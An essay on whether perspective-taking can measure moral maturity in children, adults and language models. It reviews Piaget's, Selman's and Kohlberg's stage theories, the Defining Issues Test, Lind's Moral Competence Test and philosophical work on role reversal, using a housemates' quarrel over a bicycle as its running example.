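# Perspective-Taking as a Test of Moral Development, in Humans and in Artificial Minds

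## What perspective-taking is and what a test of moral development must show

Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to someone else, or what that person believes or feels. The psychologists Jean Piaget and, later, Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral judgment matures as a person gets better at perspective-taking. Several moral philosophers have argued that a fair judgment about a conflict is one that the person making it could accept in any party's position. If they are right, one could measure a person's moral development by testing how well that person considers a conflict from all sides. Researchers have recently begun to give such tests to AI systems too.

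Suppose two housemates quarrel over a bicycle. On Saturday morning Ines borrows Daniel's to get to work. She leaves a note on the kitchen table saying she will ride back if he texts her that he needs it before noon. Daniel goes straight to the hall without seeing the note, finds the bicycle gone, misses his train and arrives late at his father's birthday lunch. That evening he tells her that she takes his things without asking. She answers that she did ask, and that he could have texted.

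To understand Daniel's side, one has to notice that the kitchen table isn't visible from the hall. He never read the note, so he believes that nobody asked him, and he sat through the lunch feeling embarrassed and disregarded. Ines had no text by noon and took the silence for a yes. She now faces an accusation that, as far as she knows, is false. Working all of this out still doesn't settle who was in the wrong, which depends on whether an unread note counts as asking and whether Ines was entitled to treat silence as consent.

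### The kinds of perspective-taking

The point about the kitchen table concerns visual perspective-taking, which psychologists divide into two levels. Level 1 is working out what another person can see, and level 2 is working out how it looks to her. Meyer, Brezack and Woodward (2024), in *Neural correlates involved in perspective-taking in early childhood*, illustrate level 1 with a child who points out a dog to a mother who cannot see it from where she stands. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an adult searched for something while a child could see two objects, one of them hidden from the adult. As a group, two-year-olds handed over the hidden object more often than chance, but eighteen-month-olds did not.

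Level 2 takes years longer to develop. In the three-mountains task, Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder showed a child a model of three mountains and asked how an observer at another position would see it. Up to the age of 9 or 10, children made many errors and often chose the view from their own seat, which psychologists call an egocentric error. Frick, Möhring and Newcombe (2014), in *Picturing perspectives*, gave 80 children a similar task on paper, in which a toy photographer points a camera at some objects and the child picks which of four photographs the figure took. Four-year-olds averaged 35% correct and eight-year-olds 76%, where guessing would give 25%. The four-year-olds' average overstates their ability, because on a third of the trials the photographer shared the child's line of sight. When the two views differed, the four-year-olds were right 9% to 31% of the time, depending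 on the arrangement.

Cognitive perspective-taking concerns what another person believes, knows or intends, and affective perspective-taking concerns what they feel. The cognitive kind overlaps with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others. The usual test of theory of mind in young children is a false-belief task. Sally puts a ball in one box and leaves, and another character moves it to a second box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who understands that Sally still believes the ball is where she left it will point to the first box. Three-year-olds consistently point to where the ball really is, while most children get it right by about four and a half to five, according to Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*. In the quarrel over the bicycle, Daniel and Ines each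 hold a false belief. He believes that nobody tried to ask him, and she believes that he had read the note and did not mind.

Children may be good at one kind of perspective-taking and poor at another. In *Investigating perspective taking and caregiver-proxy–child communication attitude agreement in early childhood stuttering*, Winters and Byrd (2026) tested 111 children aged 3 to 6. About 8% performed above chance on the cognitive task, compared with 56% on the affective one, though I would be cautious about the size of that gap.

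The study included only children who stutter, with no fluent comparison group, and the two tasks may simply differ in difficulty. Earlier findings are mixed on whether the two skills develop together.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of specialists to agree on definitions. Of the panel, 82.5% accepted perspective-taking as the process of representing others' mental states "by adopting their perspective", and 85% backed replacing the terms "cognitive" and "affective perspective-taking". The panel also proposed calling the general ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that people draw on when mentalizing. The older terms remain common (Winters and Byrd use them), but the panel's proposal reflects a real distinction, since one can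 infer that Daniel is angry from the general rule that people dislike losing the use of their things, without imagining the morning from his position.

Judging a quarrel also takes more than switching from one's own view to another person's. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, review an experiment in which coloured filters made an object look different to an adult and to a child. Three-year-olds were right 71% of the time when they only had to choose by the adult's view, but 44% of the time, no better than chance, when they had to compare that view with their own. Children aged four and a half scored 79% and 74% on the two tasks. The experiment tested colours, not grievances, but anyone judging between Ines and Daniel also faces the harder task of keeping both views in mind at once.

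### Empathic concern

Ruth, a friend of both housemates, might get every detail of the quarrel right and merely find it funny. She would then lack empathic concern, which means caring about another's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes this concern, which it also calls sympathy, from several states that tend to occur with it, as they might for a guest at the funeral of a friend's child. In emotional contagion, one catches a mood from people nearby and experiences it as one's own. In empathy proper, one shares something of another's feeling and knows whose feeling it is. In personal distress, one feels bad because of another's trouble, but one's attention stays on oneself.

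People can feel concern without sharing another's feelings, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to prompt it. Shared feeling can also fail to produce concern, because a person overwhelmed by another's pain can become unable to attend to the sufferer at all. Decety and Cowell (2014) therefore argue in *Friends or foes* that the link between empathy and morality is less direct than it looks, and that researchers need to treat emotional sharing, empathic concern and perspective-taking separately.

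Questionnaire scores suggest that empathic concern and perspective-taking are loosely related. In *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, the two correlated at 0.32 among 259 people, so they shared about a tenth of their variance. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* compared such scores with what people reported from daily life. Empathic concern predicted moments of compassion better than perspective-taking did (correlations of 0.37 and 0.22). It also predicted moments of perspective-taking almost as well as the perspective-taking scale did (0.23 and 0.26), so the two are hardly independent. All of these numbers come from self-report. The perspective-taking scale measures how much people say they try to see things from other viewpoints, so someone who constantly tries and gets it wrong will score high.

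### What "moral development" may mean

Moral judgment is a person's view of what is right and her reasons for it. Moral motivation is how much she wants to act on that view when she also wants other things. Moral conduct is what she does. Ines may conclude that she owes Daniel an apology but not want to give one because he shouted, or she may want to apologise but not do it. Perspective-taking could matter a great deal to one of these three and little to another. Tsoi and Young (2018), in *Moral reasoning*, discuss the role of theory of mind in moral judgment separately from its role in moral behaviour towards friends, foes and members of other groups.

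Kohlberg studied moral judgment by telling people stories and asking what the characters ought to do. In the best-known story, the Heinz dilemma, a woman is close to death, and her doctors know of one drug that could save her, a form of radium that a local druggist has just discovered. The druggist pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, tries to borrow from everyone he knows and raises about $1,000. He tells the druggist that his wife is dying and asks for a lower price or more time to pay. The druggist refuses because he discovered the drug and intends to make money from it. Heinz becomes desperate and breaks into the laboratory to steal the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that, and why or why not.

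Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, regardless of their verdict. A respondent who says that Heinz may steal the drug because it is really worth only $200 is reasoning at the lowest of Kohlberg's six stages, and so is one who says that he may not because he will go to prison. A better answer has to consider both the druggist's claim to his discovery and Heinz's wife, whose life is at stake and who never speaks in the story. But even an excellent answer is evidence only of the respondent's judgment, not of what they would do for a sick neighbour.

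### Four readings of the standard

The weakest-sounding claim is that perspective-taking is necessary for moral maturity. A single clear case of a morally mature person who cannot work out other people's positions would refute it, but inability is hard to establish because people fail tests for many reasons. Ghrear and colleagues gave 230 children aged 3 to 6 a false-belief task with four boxes. On some trials the experimenter told the child which box the object had moved to, as in the classic task, and on others only that it had moved. When the children did not know the new location, three-year-olds did as well as five- and six-year-olds. This suggests that the classic task is hard for young children partly because they must set aside what they know. However, a child who does not know where the object went has only one box to name, and might name it without considering what the character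 in the story believes. Still, failing a false-belief task is poor proof that someone lacks the capacity.

Someone might instead hold that anyone who is good enough at perspective-taking is morally mature. A swindler who reads his victims accurately is a counterexample if maturity includes motivation or conduct, but not if it means judgment alone, since he may know that he is doing wrong. A counterexample to the judgment-only version would be someone who understands every side of a conflict and still reasons badly about who is in the right.

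Perspective-taking might also be part of moral maturity, as keeping time is part of playing the piano well. This is a stronger claim than that it is necessary, since a pianist needs oxygen but breathing is not part of playing. A counterexample to necessity would refute the claim, and so would showing that perspective-taking only supplies facts that could be learned another way. Suppose Ruth read a complete list of what Ines and Daniel each saw, believed and felt, and judged the quarrel as well as someone who had imagined both positions. Perspective-taking would then seem to be a useful source of information for moral judgment but not part of it. A defender of the claim can reply that weighing the list fairly already requires Ruth to consider her verdict from both positions, and experiments alone will not settle that dispute.

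The most modest reading treats perspective-taking as a usable measure, a score that rises and falls with moral maturity whatever the connection between them. Such a measure may work in one population and fail in another, just as shoe size is a fair guide to reading ability among schoolchildren but not among adults. It also fails if people can score well without taking another's perspective. Four-year-olds could in principle pass a false-belief task, which asks where Sally will look for a ball that was moved while she was away, by following a simple rule: whoever did not see the move does not know, and whoever does not know will look in the wrong place. There is some support for this suspicion, because many children who pass the task fail an easier-looking version in which Sally watches the ball being moved. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*,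 tested 165 children aged 4 to 7 with versions changed so that the question no longer seemed oddly obvious. The children then passed both kinds of task, even where the simple rule would have given the wrong answer. This supports the view that children really understand belief from about age four, but it took an experiment designed for the purpose to show it.

A measure also needs to be checked against an independent sign of moral maturity. Kohlberg's descriptions of his moral stages refer to considering other people's positions, so some of the correlation between perspective-taking and moral stage comes from how the stages are defined. A correlation between perspective-taking scores and how people treat one another would be stronger evidence.

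### What a language model is

A language model is an AI system that learns to continue text. During training, it predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. People, or other models standing in for them, then rate its answers, and its developers use the ratings to train it further, making the kinds of answers that were rated well more likely.

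Both steps shape how the system answers moral questions. The writing contains advice columns, novels, court judgments and sermons, and also psychology textbooks that print the Heinz dilemma and the Sally task with the expected answers. The ratings make the system favor replies that people find sensible, kind or agreeable. Suppose Ines types her account of the quarrel into a chatbot and asks whether she did anything wrong. The chatbot might produce a considerate paragraph about Daniel in the empty hall by working out his position, or because considerate people write such paragraphs and raters like to read them. A psychologist who tests a four-year-old can usually assume that the child has not read about the test and has had some quarrels of her own.

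## How Piaget, Selman and Kohlberg tied moral stages to perspective-taking

Piaget thought that children learn what is fair mainly by playing, arguing and making peace with one another, and much less from adults' orders. *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (Piaget, 1932) draws on conversations with many schoolchildren in Geneva and Neuchâtel. He studied their moral judgment, not their behaviour or feelings.

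### Piaget on marbles, cups and the authority of adults

Piaget began with marbles, a game whose rules children pass on to one another with little help from adults. He described four stages. In the first, a small child handles the marbles according to his own habits. In the second, the egocentric stage, the child enjoys the movements and plays his own version of the game even when others are playing beside him. In the third, the players cooperate and look for rules that all of them will keep. In the fourth, the oldest children become interested in the rules themselves.

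Children's view of the rules changes too. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, reports that younger children believe rules come from adults or God and that nobody may change them. Older children think players may change a rule if everyone agrees.

Piaget also told children pairs of stories and asked them to compare the characters' actions. In Crain's retelling of one pair, a boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children say the first boy did worse because he broke more. From about age 10 or 11, children judge by what each boy was trying to do. A young child who judged Ines by results would blame her for the missed train and give her no credit for the note.

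Piaget called the younger children's attitude moral realism, because they treat rules as existing independently of what anyone intends. Until about 7 or 8, they hardly separate the laws of nature from rules of conduct, and may say the sun shines only by day because it has to stay in at night. Because they see rules this way, they think someone who says something untrue by mistake has told a lie and deserves punishment.

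Piaget traced moral realism to egocentrism and the authority of adults, which reinforce each other. Egocentrism is the child's failure to notice that his own view is only one of several. Parents tell a child to have a bath before bed and never to tell lies. He cannot yet grasp the reasons, so these orders seem to him as fixed as the sunrise. He also loves and respects his parents, so obeying them feels right in itself. Because an order settles the matter before he has to compare his view with anyone else's, he stays egocentric.

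Two children of the same age cannot settle a dispute this way. If one says the marble was out and the other says it was in, neither has to obey, and the game stops until they agree. Each has to find out what the other thinks and compare it with his own view. Piaget believed that only this kind of cooperation could free a child from egocentrism, and that it also taught him to consider intentions. Adults can help by discussing things with the child as an equal, though Piaget thought most parents and schools did the opposite.

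The children's ideas of justice changed in the same direction. Up to age 7 or 8, they thought whatever an adult commanded was just. Between about 8 and 11, they insisted on equal treatment, even when this conflicted with authority. From 11 or 12, they began to allow for circumstances, for example by favouring younger children. Children of 6 and 7 said hitting back was naughty, though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds thought it was fair. One 10-year-old boy preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget thought such children had begun to look for conduct that both sides could reciprocate indefinitely. This is close to what Kohlberg later called reversibility. A moral judgment is reversible if the person making it could still accept it after trading places with the other party.

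Piaget's evidence that children's answers change with age is stronger than his evidence for why they change. He compared groups of children aged 5 to 7 with groups aged 10 to 12 and found that the older groups were better organised and cared more about equality. But the older children had also had several more years of schooling, so the comparison cannot show that cooperation produced the change. He admitted that systematic research on the effect of parents was lacking. He relied instead on memoirs, novels and case histories, and suggested observing families on trains on Sunday evenings. He also wrote that the two moralities follow one another without forming definite stages, so Crain's summary of the findings as a two-stage theory simplifies them.

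### Selman's levels of role-taking

Piaget's account does not specify how much of another person's view a child can grasp at each age. The American psychologist Robert Selman studied this as role-taking, by which he meant seeing oneself and others from each party's position and relating those views to one another.

In one of Selman's stories, an eight-year-old called Holly loves climbing trees. After she falls from one, unhurt, her father makes her promise to stop. Later she meets Shawn, whose kitten is stuck in a tree and may fall at any moment. Holly is the only child there who climbs well enough to reach it. Selman asked children what Holly would do and what her father would think, and he sorted their answers into five levels with approximate, overlapping age ranges.

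At Level 0, between about ages 3 and 6, a child does not separate her own view from other people's. She says that Holly will save the kitten and that Holly's father won't mind, because he likes kittens. The child likes kittens and assumes the father does too, though nothing in the story suggests it.

At Level 1, from about 6 to 8, a child understands that people may think differently because they know different things. She says that Holly's father would be angry if he did not know why Holly had climbed the tree, but would see that she had a good reason once he knew. It does not occur to her that he might know everything and still be angry, because he cares more about Holly's safety than about a kitten. Adults make this mistake too, as Ines would if she expected Daniel's anger to vanish as soon as he learned about the note.

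At Level 2, from about age 8 to 10, children understand that people also differ in what they value, and that other people think about *them*. A typical child says that Holly will climb because she knows her father will understand. When asked whether the father would want her to climb, the same child says no, because he would worry. The child can take each view in turn but cannot yet consider both at once.

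A child at Level 3, aged about 10 to 12, can look at both people as a bystander would. The child explains that Holly wanted to help the kitten but knew she was not supposed to climb, and that Holly's father knew about the promise but could not have known about the kitten.

At Level 4, from about age 12, adolescents also consider the norms of the society the people live in. When asked whether Holly deserves punishment, they typically say no, because her father should understand that we have to treat animals humanely. This answer is a moral judgment, since it concerns what the father ought to accept rather than what he thinks. Role-taking and moral reasoning are therefore hard to tell apart at the top of Selman's scale.

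### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into adolescence. Crain describes Kohlberg's core sample as 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, while Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, put the number at 84. Kohlberg asked the boys about Heinz, who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife, and about similar dilemmas. He used the reasons they gave to distinguish six stages, two each at the pre-conventional, conventional and post-conventional levels. As people move up the stages, they consider the views of more people.

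At Stage 1, a child does not realise that other people's interests may differ from his own, and he thinks that whatever the authorities permit is right. He usually opposes the theft because Heinz will be punished, but he may approve if he thinks Heinz took nothing big and will get away with it.

At Stage 2 a child knows that Heinz and the druggist want different things. He thinks that each may pursue his own interest and that fairness means a good trade. One boy told Kohlberg that Heinz could steal the drug if he wanted to keep his wife alive, but didn't have to if he would rather have a younger, better-looking wife.

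Stage 3 requires a third-person view that combines the views of the people involved. At this stage people judge others by their motives and by what family and friends expect of them. Don, aged 13, blamed the druggist for overcharging and letting someone die. He thought anyone who loved his wife would have done what Heinz did, and that a judge would look at all sides.

At Stage 4 people reason from the viewpoint of society as a whole. Many say Heinz meant well but that they cannot condone the theft. One respondent said there would be chaos if everybody set up his own beliefs about right and wrong.

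At Stage 5 people step back from their own society and ask which rights and procedures any good society would have. One young man said Heinz had a duty to save his wife, because life is more important than property, and that Heinz should do the same for a stranger. He thought the judge should still punish him, but lightly.

Stage 6 reasoning requires taking the position of every party and looking for a solution that respects them all equally. The druggist would have to imagine being the dying woman. He could do this by reasoning as if he did not know which of the three people he would turn out to be, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Kohlberg believed that even the druggist would then put life before property, though whether his agreement would justify the verdict is a separate philosophical question.

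"Perspective" means different things at different stages. At Stages 2 and 3 it means the views of particular people, such as Heinz and the druggist. At Stage 4 it means the view of society as a whole, which has no beliefs or feelings to work out, and at Stage 5 it means the view of an imaginary person choosing a good society. Ines might be excellent at guessing what Daniel believes about his bicycle, yet never ask what would happen if everyone borrowed things by leaving a note. So a test of theory of mind covers only part of what Kohlberg meant by role-taking.

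### Why role-taking is supposed to be necessary but not enough

Kohlberg held that each moral stage requires a corresponding stage of role-taking, which in turn requires a corresponding logical stage. The logical stages come from Piaget's theory of intelligence. In the concrete operations stage, children reason logically about actual objects and events. In the formal operations stage, which begins at around age 11, they can also reason about possibilities.

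According to the psychologist Lawrence Walker, logical development comes first and gives a child an understanding of how things are. Role-taking then adds the recognition that each person has their own interpretation of them, and moral judgment adds a view of how people should treat one another. Walker took Kohlberg's claim to mean that a child needs two things to reach Stage 3 of moral judgment: the beginnings of formal operations and the third stage of role-taking, at which the child can look at both parties as a bystander would.

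Suppose a girl understands how Holly's promise looks to Holly, her father and a bystander, but says that Heinz shouldn't steal because he will go to prison. Her case is compatible with Kohlberg's claim that role-taking makes a moral stage possible but doesn't guarantee it. The claim does rule out a boy who reasons at Stage 3 about Heinz but cannot take a bystander's view of Holly and her father, so Kohlberg would be wrong if researchers found many such boys.

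Kohlberg thought people like this girl move to the next stage when others challenge their views. Crain imagines a young man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it. A woman points out that Nazi Germany was well organised but not particularly moral. The man cannot fit this into his view and may begin to ask what makes a society good. Like Piaget, Kohlberg thought such discussions work best when nobody feels pressured to conform to authority.

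Part of the claim is true by definition, because the description of Stage 3 includes the third-person view. A defender of Kohlberg could also explain away a boy who seemed to be a counterexample by saying that his answer about Heinz showed an ability that the Holly story missed.

Kohlberg and his colleagues later looked for perspective-taking outside the stages as well. Snarey and Samuelson explain that Kohlberg's group divided respondents into two types using nine criteria, one of which was reversibility. Type A respondents consider the dilemma from only one point of view, while Type B respondents understand the other person's. Both types occur at every stage from Stage 2 to the transition between Stages 4 and 5, which makes it harder to treat a person's moral stage as a measure of how well they consider all sides.

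The types seemed to predict what people did. Kohlberg had data on 26 students from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the Type B students, 86% refused to go on, compared with 18% of those whose type was ambiguous and none of the Type A students.

With only 26 students in three groups, 86% could mean six people out of seven. Reversibility also may not have made the difference, because another of the nine criteria is that a person does not rely on external authority, and people who meet that criterion would be expected to disobey an experimenter.

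### Scoring the Moral Judgment Interview

Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview is a conversation about several dilemmas. The interviewer asks about the theft itself, then follows up with questions such as whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights and what sentence the judge should give him.

The follow-up questions matter because people at different stages can give the same answer. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law. When the interviewer asks why that matters, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult explains what laws do for society. Similarly, an appeal to a "right to life" belongs to Stage 4 if the speaker believes in the right because his church or community does, and to Stage 5 if he has tried to work out what any society ought to value.

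A scorer matches the reasons to descriptions in a manual and assigns them to stages. People usually give reasons from more than one stage, so the scorer assigns a major stage and, where needed, a minor one, based on how much of the reasoning falls at each. Other judges then independently score a sample of the interviews. Kohlberg found that the judges largely agreed, though Crain advises anyone who uses the interview to check the agreement again.

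Kohlberg at first scored some people at Stage 6, but he removed the stage from his scoring manual because he and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way. He had also concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish Stage 6 from Stage 5. By 1983 he was calling Stage 6 a "theoretical stage" and scoring all post-conventional answers as Stage 5. Crain described the removal as temporary, but it leaves the interview without a separate score for the one stage that explicitly requires people to judge a conflict from every position.

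Kohlberg met people who seemed to reason this way. A 32-year-old woman he called Joan treated the Heinz dilemma as a dialogue between competing claims and took each person's role in turn. Joan worked for a judge with young people in the court's care, and she lost her job after letting one of them escape to a better home and giving her money for the bus. Kohlberg thought this confirmed that Joan's reasoning was post-conventional.

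Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, proposed a different solution, redefining Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people that no individual can have alone. If they are right, no interview with one person could detect it, however good the dilemmas.

### The Defining Issues Test

Interviews take a long time to score, and the results depend on how well people express themselves. In the early 1970s, the psychologist James Rest and his colleagues developed the Defining Issues Test, in which people rank ready-made considerations instead of producing their own. According to *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), Kohlberg joked that getting a moral score out of a multiple-choice test was like turning lead into gold.

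The standard form has six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz, each followed by 12 considerations. The respondent rates how important each consideration is and then ranks the top four. Some considerations represent Stages 5 and 6, and Rest called these principled items. A principled item earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, so the maximum is 10 points per dilemma and 60 for the whole test. The P score is the respondent's total as a percentage of 60.

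Here is the calculation for an invented respondent:

| Dilemma | Places she gives to principled items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz | first and third | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Dilemma 2 | second | 3 |
| Dilemma 3 | none | 0 |
| Dilemma 4 | first and fourth | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Dilemma 5 | third and fourth | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Dilemma 6 | second and third | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Total | | 22 |

Her P score is 22 ÷ 60 × 100, or about 36.7. The highest possible score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four principled items. The score does not place her in a stage, because Rest thought people use several stages at once and develop by using the higher ones more and the lower ones less.

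Her verdict on Heinz has no effect on the score. Nor does it matter which other items she ranks, so she would also get 36.7 if she filled the remaining places with worries about prison instead of concern for social order. Rest and colleagues therefore proposed another index, N2, which also uses the ratings:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of Stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of Stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings of all these items

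They then rescaled the result so that it had the same average and spread as P. Someone can now raise her score by rejecting poor considerations as well as by favouring good ones. In four studies of moral education with 502 participants in all, both scores rose, but the rise was clearer in N2, which had a t statistic (the average change divided by the uncertainty in that average) of 13.94, compared with 11.20 for P.

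Rest and colleagues used six criteria to decide whether a score measured moral judgment. For example, they expected the score to be higher for doctoral students in moral philosophy than for junior high school pupils, to rise over time, and to correlate with helpful behaviour and support for civil liberties. None of the six compares the score with a separate test of perspective-taking. People may recognise a good consideration when they read it, even if they would never have thought of it, so a high P score is weak evidence that someone worked out the druggist's or the wife's position unaided.

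### Lind's Moral Competence Test

The German psychologist Georg Lind wanted to know whether people can recognise a good argument when it opposes their own view. In his Moral Competence Test, respondents give their verdict on a dilemma, then rate arguments for and against that verdict. Lind wrote the arguments to represent Kohlberg's stages. His C index is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that depends on the stage of the argument.

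As a simplified example, suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all think that Heinz was right to steal the drug. Each rates four arguments from −4 to +4. The "good" arguments come from a high stage and the "poor" ones from a low stage.

| | Good argument for stealing | Poor argument for stealing | Good argument against | Poor argument against | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +4 | +4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
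| Ben | +4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 50 |
| Clara | +4 | −4 | +4 | −4 | 100 |

Anna accepts every argument that supports her verdict and rejects all others. Clara has a view of her own, but her ratings depend only on the quality of the argument. Half of the variation in Ben's ratings comes from the argument's quality and half from which side it supports.

Lind found that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage statements grows from high school to college. Rest and colleagues say this finding helped them develop N2. But when they calculated the C index from Defining Issues Test data, it did no better than the P score. This was a weak test of Lind's idea, because the Defining Issues Test gives respondents issues to consider rather than matched arguments for and against their own verdict.

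Rating an opponent's argument fairly resembles judging a quarrel from both sides more than ranking considerations does. But Lind's test gives respondents the opposing arguments, so they do not have to work out what the other person thinks. Ines might score well on such a test, and admit that Daniel had a good point once he had made it, without having thought of it herself.

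## Philosophical arguments for and against judging morality by role reversal

Kohlberg believed that a druggist who imagined being Heinz's dying wife would agree that her life should come before his property. Even if he was right, it takes a further argument to show that the druggist's agreement makes the verdict correct. Kohlberg gave one in his 1973 article "The Claim to Moral Adequacy of a Highest Stage of Moral Judgment".

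Kohlberg started from the purpose of moral judgments, which is to settle people's conflicting claims. A verdict that the druggist can accept only while he remains the druggist has not settled his conflict with Heinz. If the two men traded places, each would begin to defend what he had just attacked. A verdict that both could accept in either position would still settle the conflict after the trade, so Kohlberg considered more reversible judgments better.

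Kohlberg took the idea of reversibility from Piaget's work on logic. A small boy may say he has a brother but deny that his brother has one. An older child understands that the relation holds in both directions. Kohlberg thought a mature person understands claims and duties in the same way.

If this argument works, perspective-taking is part of good moral judgment as well as a way to gather facts for it. Even if Ruth knew every fact about the two housemates' quarrel, she would still have to ask whether she would accept her own verdict if she were Ines, and if she were Daniel.

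### Moral musical chairs

Kohlberg's procedure, which he called ideal role-taking and also "moral musical chairs", has three steps. The person deciding imagines being each of the people involved and considers every claim they could make. She then identifies the claims that someone could still uphold without knowing which of those people he was. Finally, she acts on those claims.

The Heinz dilemma has three roles. Heinz's wife can claim the drug because she will die without it. The druggist can claim the right to keep his property and sell it at his own price. Heinz can claim that he may take the drug on his wife's behalf.

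When the wife imagines being the druggist, she would lose one dose of a drug that she could make again, and she can still hold that a dying person should have it. When the druggist imagines being the wife, he has to hold that he should die because Heinz could raise only $1,000 of the $2,000 price. Kohlberg thought that the druggist could not uphold his claim from her position, and had been able to make it only by ignoring that position. The druggist's claim therefore fails, but the wife's survives, and so does Heinz's, because it rests on hers.

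One can also use the procedure to judge claims other than whether the theft is justified. The druggist might ask Heinz to leave the $1,000, pay the rest when he can and not wreck the laboratory. Heinz and his wife could accept these requests whichever person's position they took, so the requests remain valid even though the druggist's main claim does not.

The second step makes the procedure more demanding than the Golden Rule. Kant objected that a criminal could use the Golden Rule against the judge about to sentence him, since the judge would not want to go to prison either. In musical chairs, the criminal must also imagine himself as his victim and as the people he might rob next, and his claim to go free must still seem justified from their positions.

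### What Smith, Mead, Hare, Rawls and Habermas add

Two centuries earlier, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith had also asked people to leave their own position. When my interests conflict with yours, he wrote, I should look at them from the place of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us, rather than from my place or yours. This impartial spectator judges feelings as well as actions. He might share Daniel's annoyance about the missed train but not approve of his refusing to speak to Ines for a month. Kohlberg's procedure sorts claims and gives little guidance on how angry anyone should be.

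Smith did not expect sympathy to make people impartial. He imagined a man who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. But he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith concluded that the man holds back because he sees himself as the spectator would, as one person among many.

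The American philosopher George Herbert Mead thought that people could not have a self without taking other people's positions, because a child becomes aware of himself by adopting others' attitudes towards him. Kohlberg probably took his view of the self from Mead, according to Boyd in *The Character of Moral Development*. Mead also held that the method of morality is to consider all the perspectives involved, and that a moral judgment claims the agreement of everyone who can rationally appreciate the situation. If he was right about the self, every normal adult has learned to take others' positions. But that includes swindlers, so his account of the self doesn't by itself explain why people should use the ability fairly.

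In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued from the meaning of the word "ought" that anyone who says a person ought to do something is prescribing the same for every relevantly similar case, including cases in which he himself is on the receiving end. Hare called this property of moral judgments universalizability. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. B would like to say that he ought to have A locked up, but then he must also say that C ought to have B locked up, which he is unlikely to accept.

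Boyd quotes Kohlberg's remark that reversibility "is not quite the same as universalizability". The druggist could apply his rule to everyone by letting every owner set his own price, but reversibility requires that he would still accept the rule if he were the customer who cannot pay. Hare reached much the same point by adding that people must really be willing to live under their own prescriptions, whichever party they turn out to be.

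John Rawls replaced the exchange of roles with ignorance of one's own role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, in what he called the original position. They can be entirely self-interested, because none of them knows which interests to favour. Kohlberg thought this procedure would reach the same answers as his own, ideal role-taking, which starts from concern for each person rather than from self-interest.

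The two can come apart, however. Someone who knows who he is can sit in every chair, understand everyone and still give his own claims extra weight. Rawls's veil prevents this, but it does not tell people how to choose. Suppose a policy would give nine people 10 units of well-being each and cost a tenth person 60. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would expect to gain:

(9 × 10 − 60) ÷ 10 = 3

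The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil would maximise this average and so accept the policy. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic terms of their whole lives should judge by the worst position, and so reject it. Both would probably let Heinz take the drug, because his wife's loss is the worst single outcome and far greater than the druggist's. In other cases, though, two people can reverse roles conscientiously and still disagree.

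The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that one person can carry out Rawls's procedure alone. In his discourse ethics, a rule is valid only if all those affected could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it, and they have to find this out by talking to one another. Nobody in Kohlberg's story asks Heinz's wife what she wants. She might want the drug whatever happens to Heinz, or she might rather die than have him go to prison. A person reversing roles alone has to make up her claims. Sonnert and Commons moved Kohlberg's theory toward Habermas's by redefining Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people.

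Real conversations, unlike imaginary ones, can be distorted by unequal power. The druggist has the drug, so Heinz has to beg. Habermas therefore required that everyone be free to speak and object, and that nobody give way except to the better argument. He thought that people who argue seriously already accept these conditions, since one cannot claim to have convinced somebody by threatening him. But few real disputes meet the conditions, and infants and future generations cannot take part, so someone still has to imagine what they would say.

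### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Kohlberg assumed that morality exists to settle conflicts between claims. Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, objects that this presupposes an ethics of justice without proving it. Kohlberg argued that a mature moral principle must be one that everybody could adopt in every situation, and that only justice qualifies. When he had to defend this, he resorted to saying that nobody had proposed a satisfactory alternative. Crysdale answers that Christian moral philosophy has long put love at the centre.

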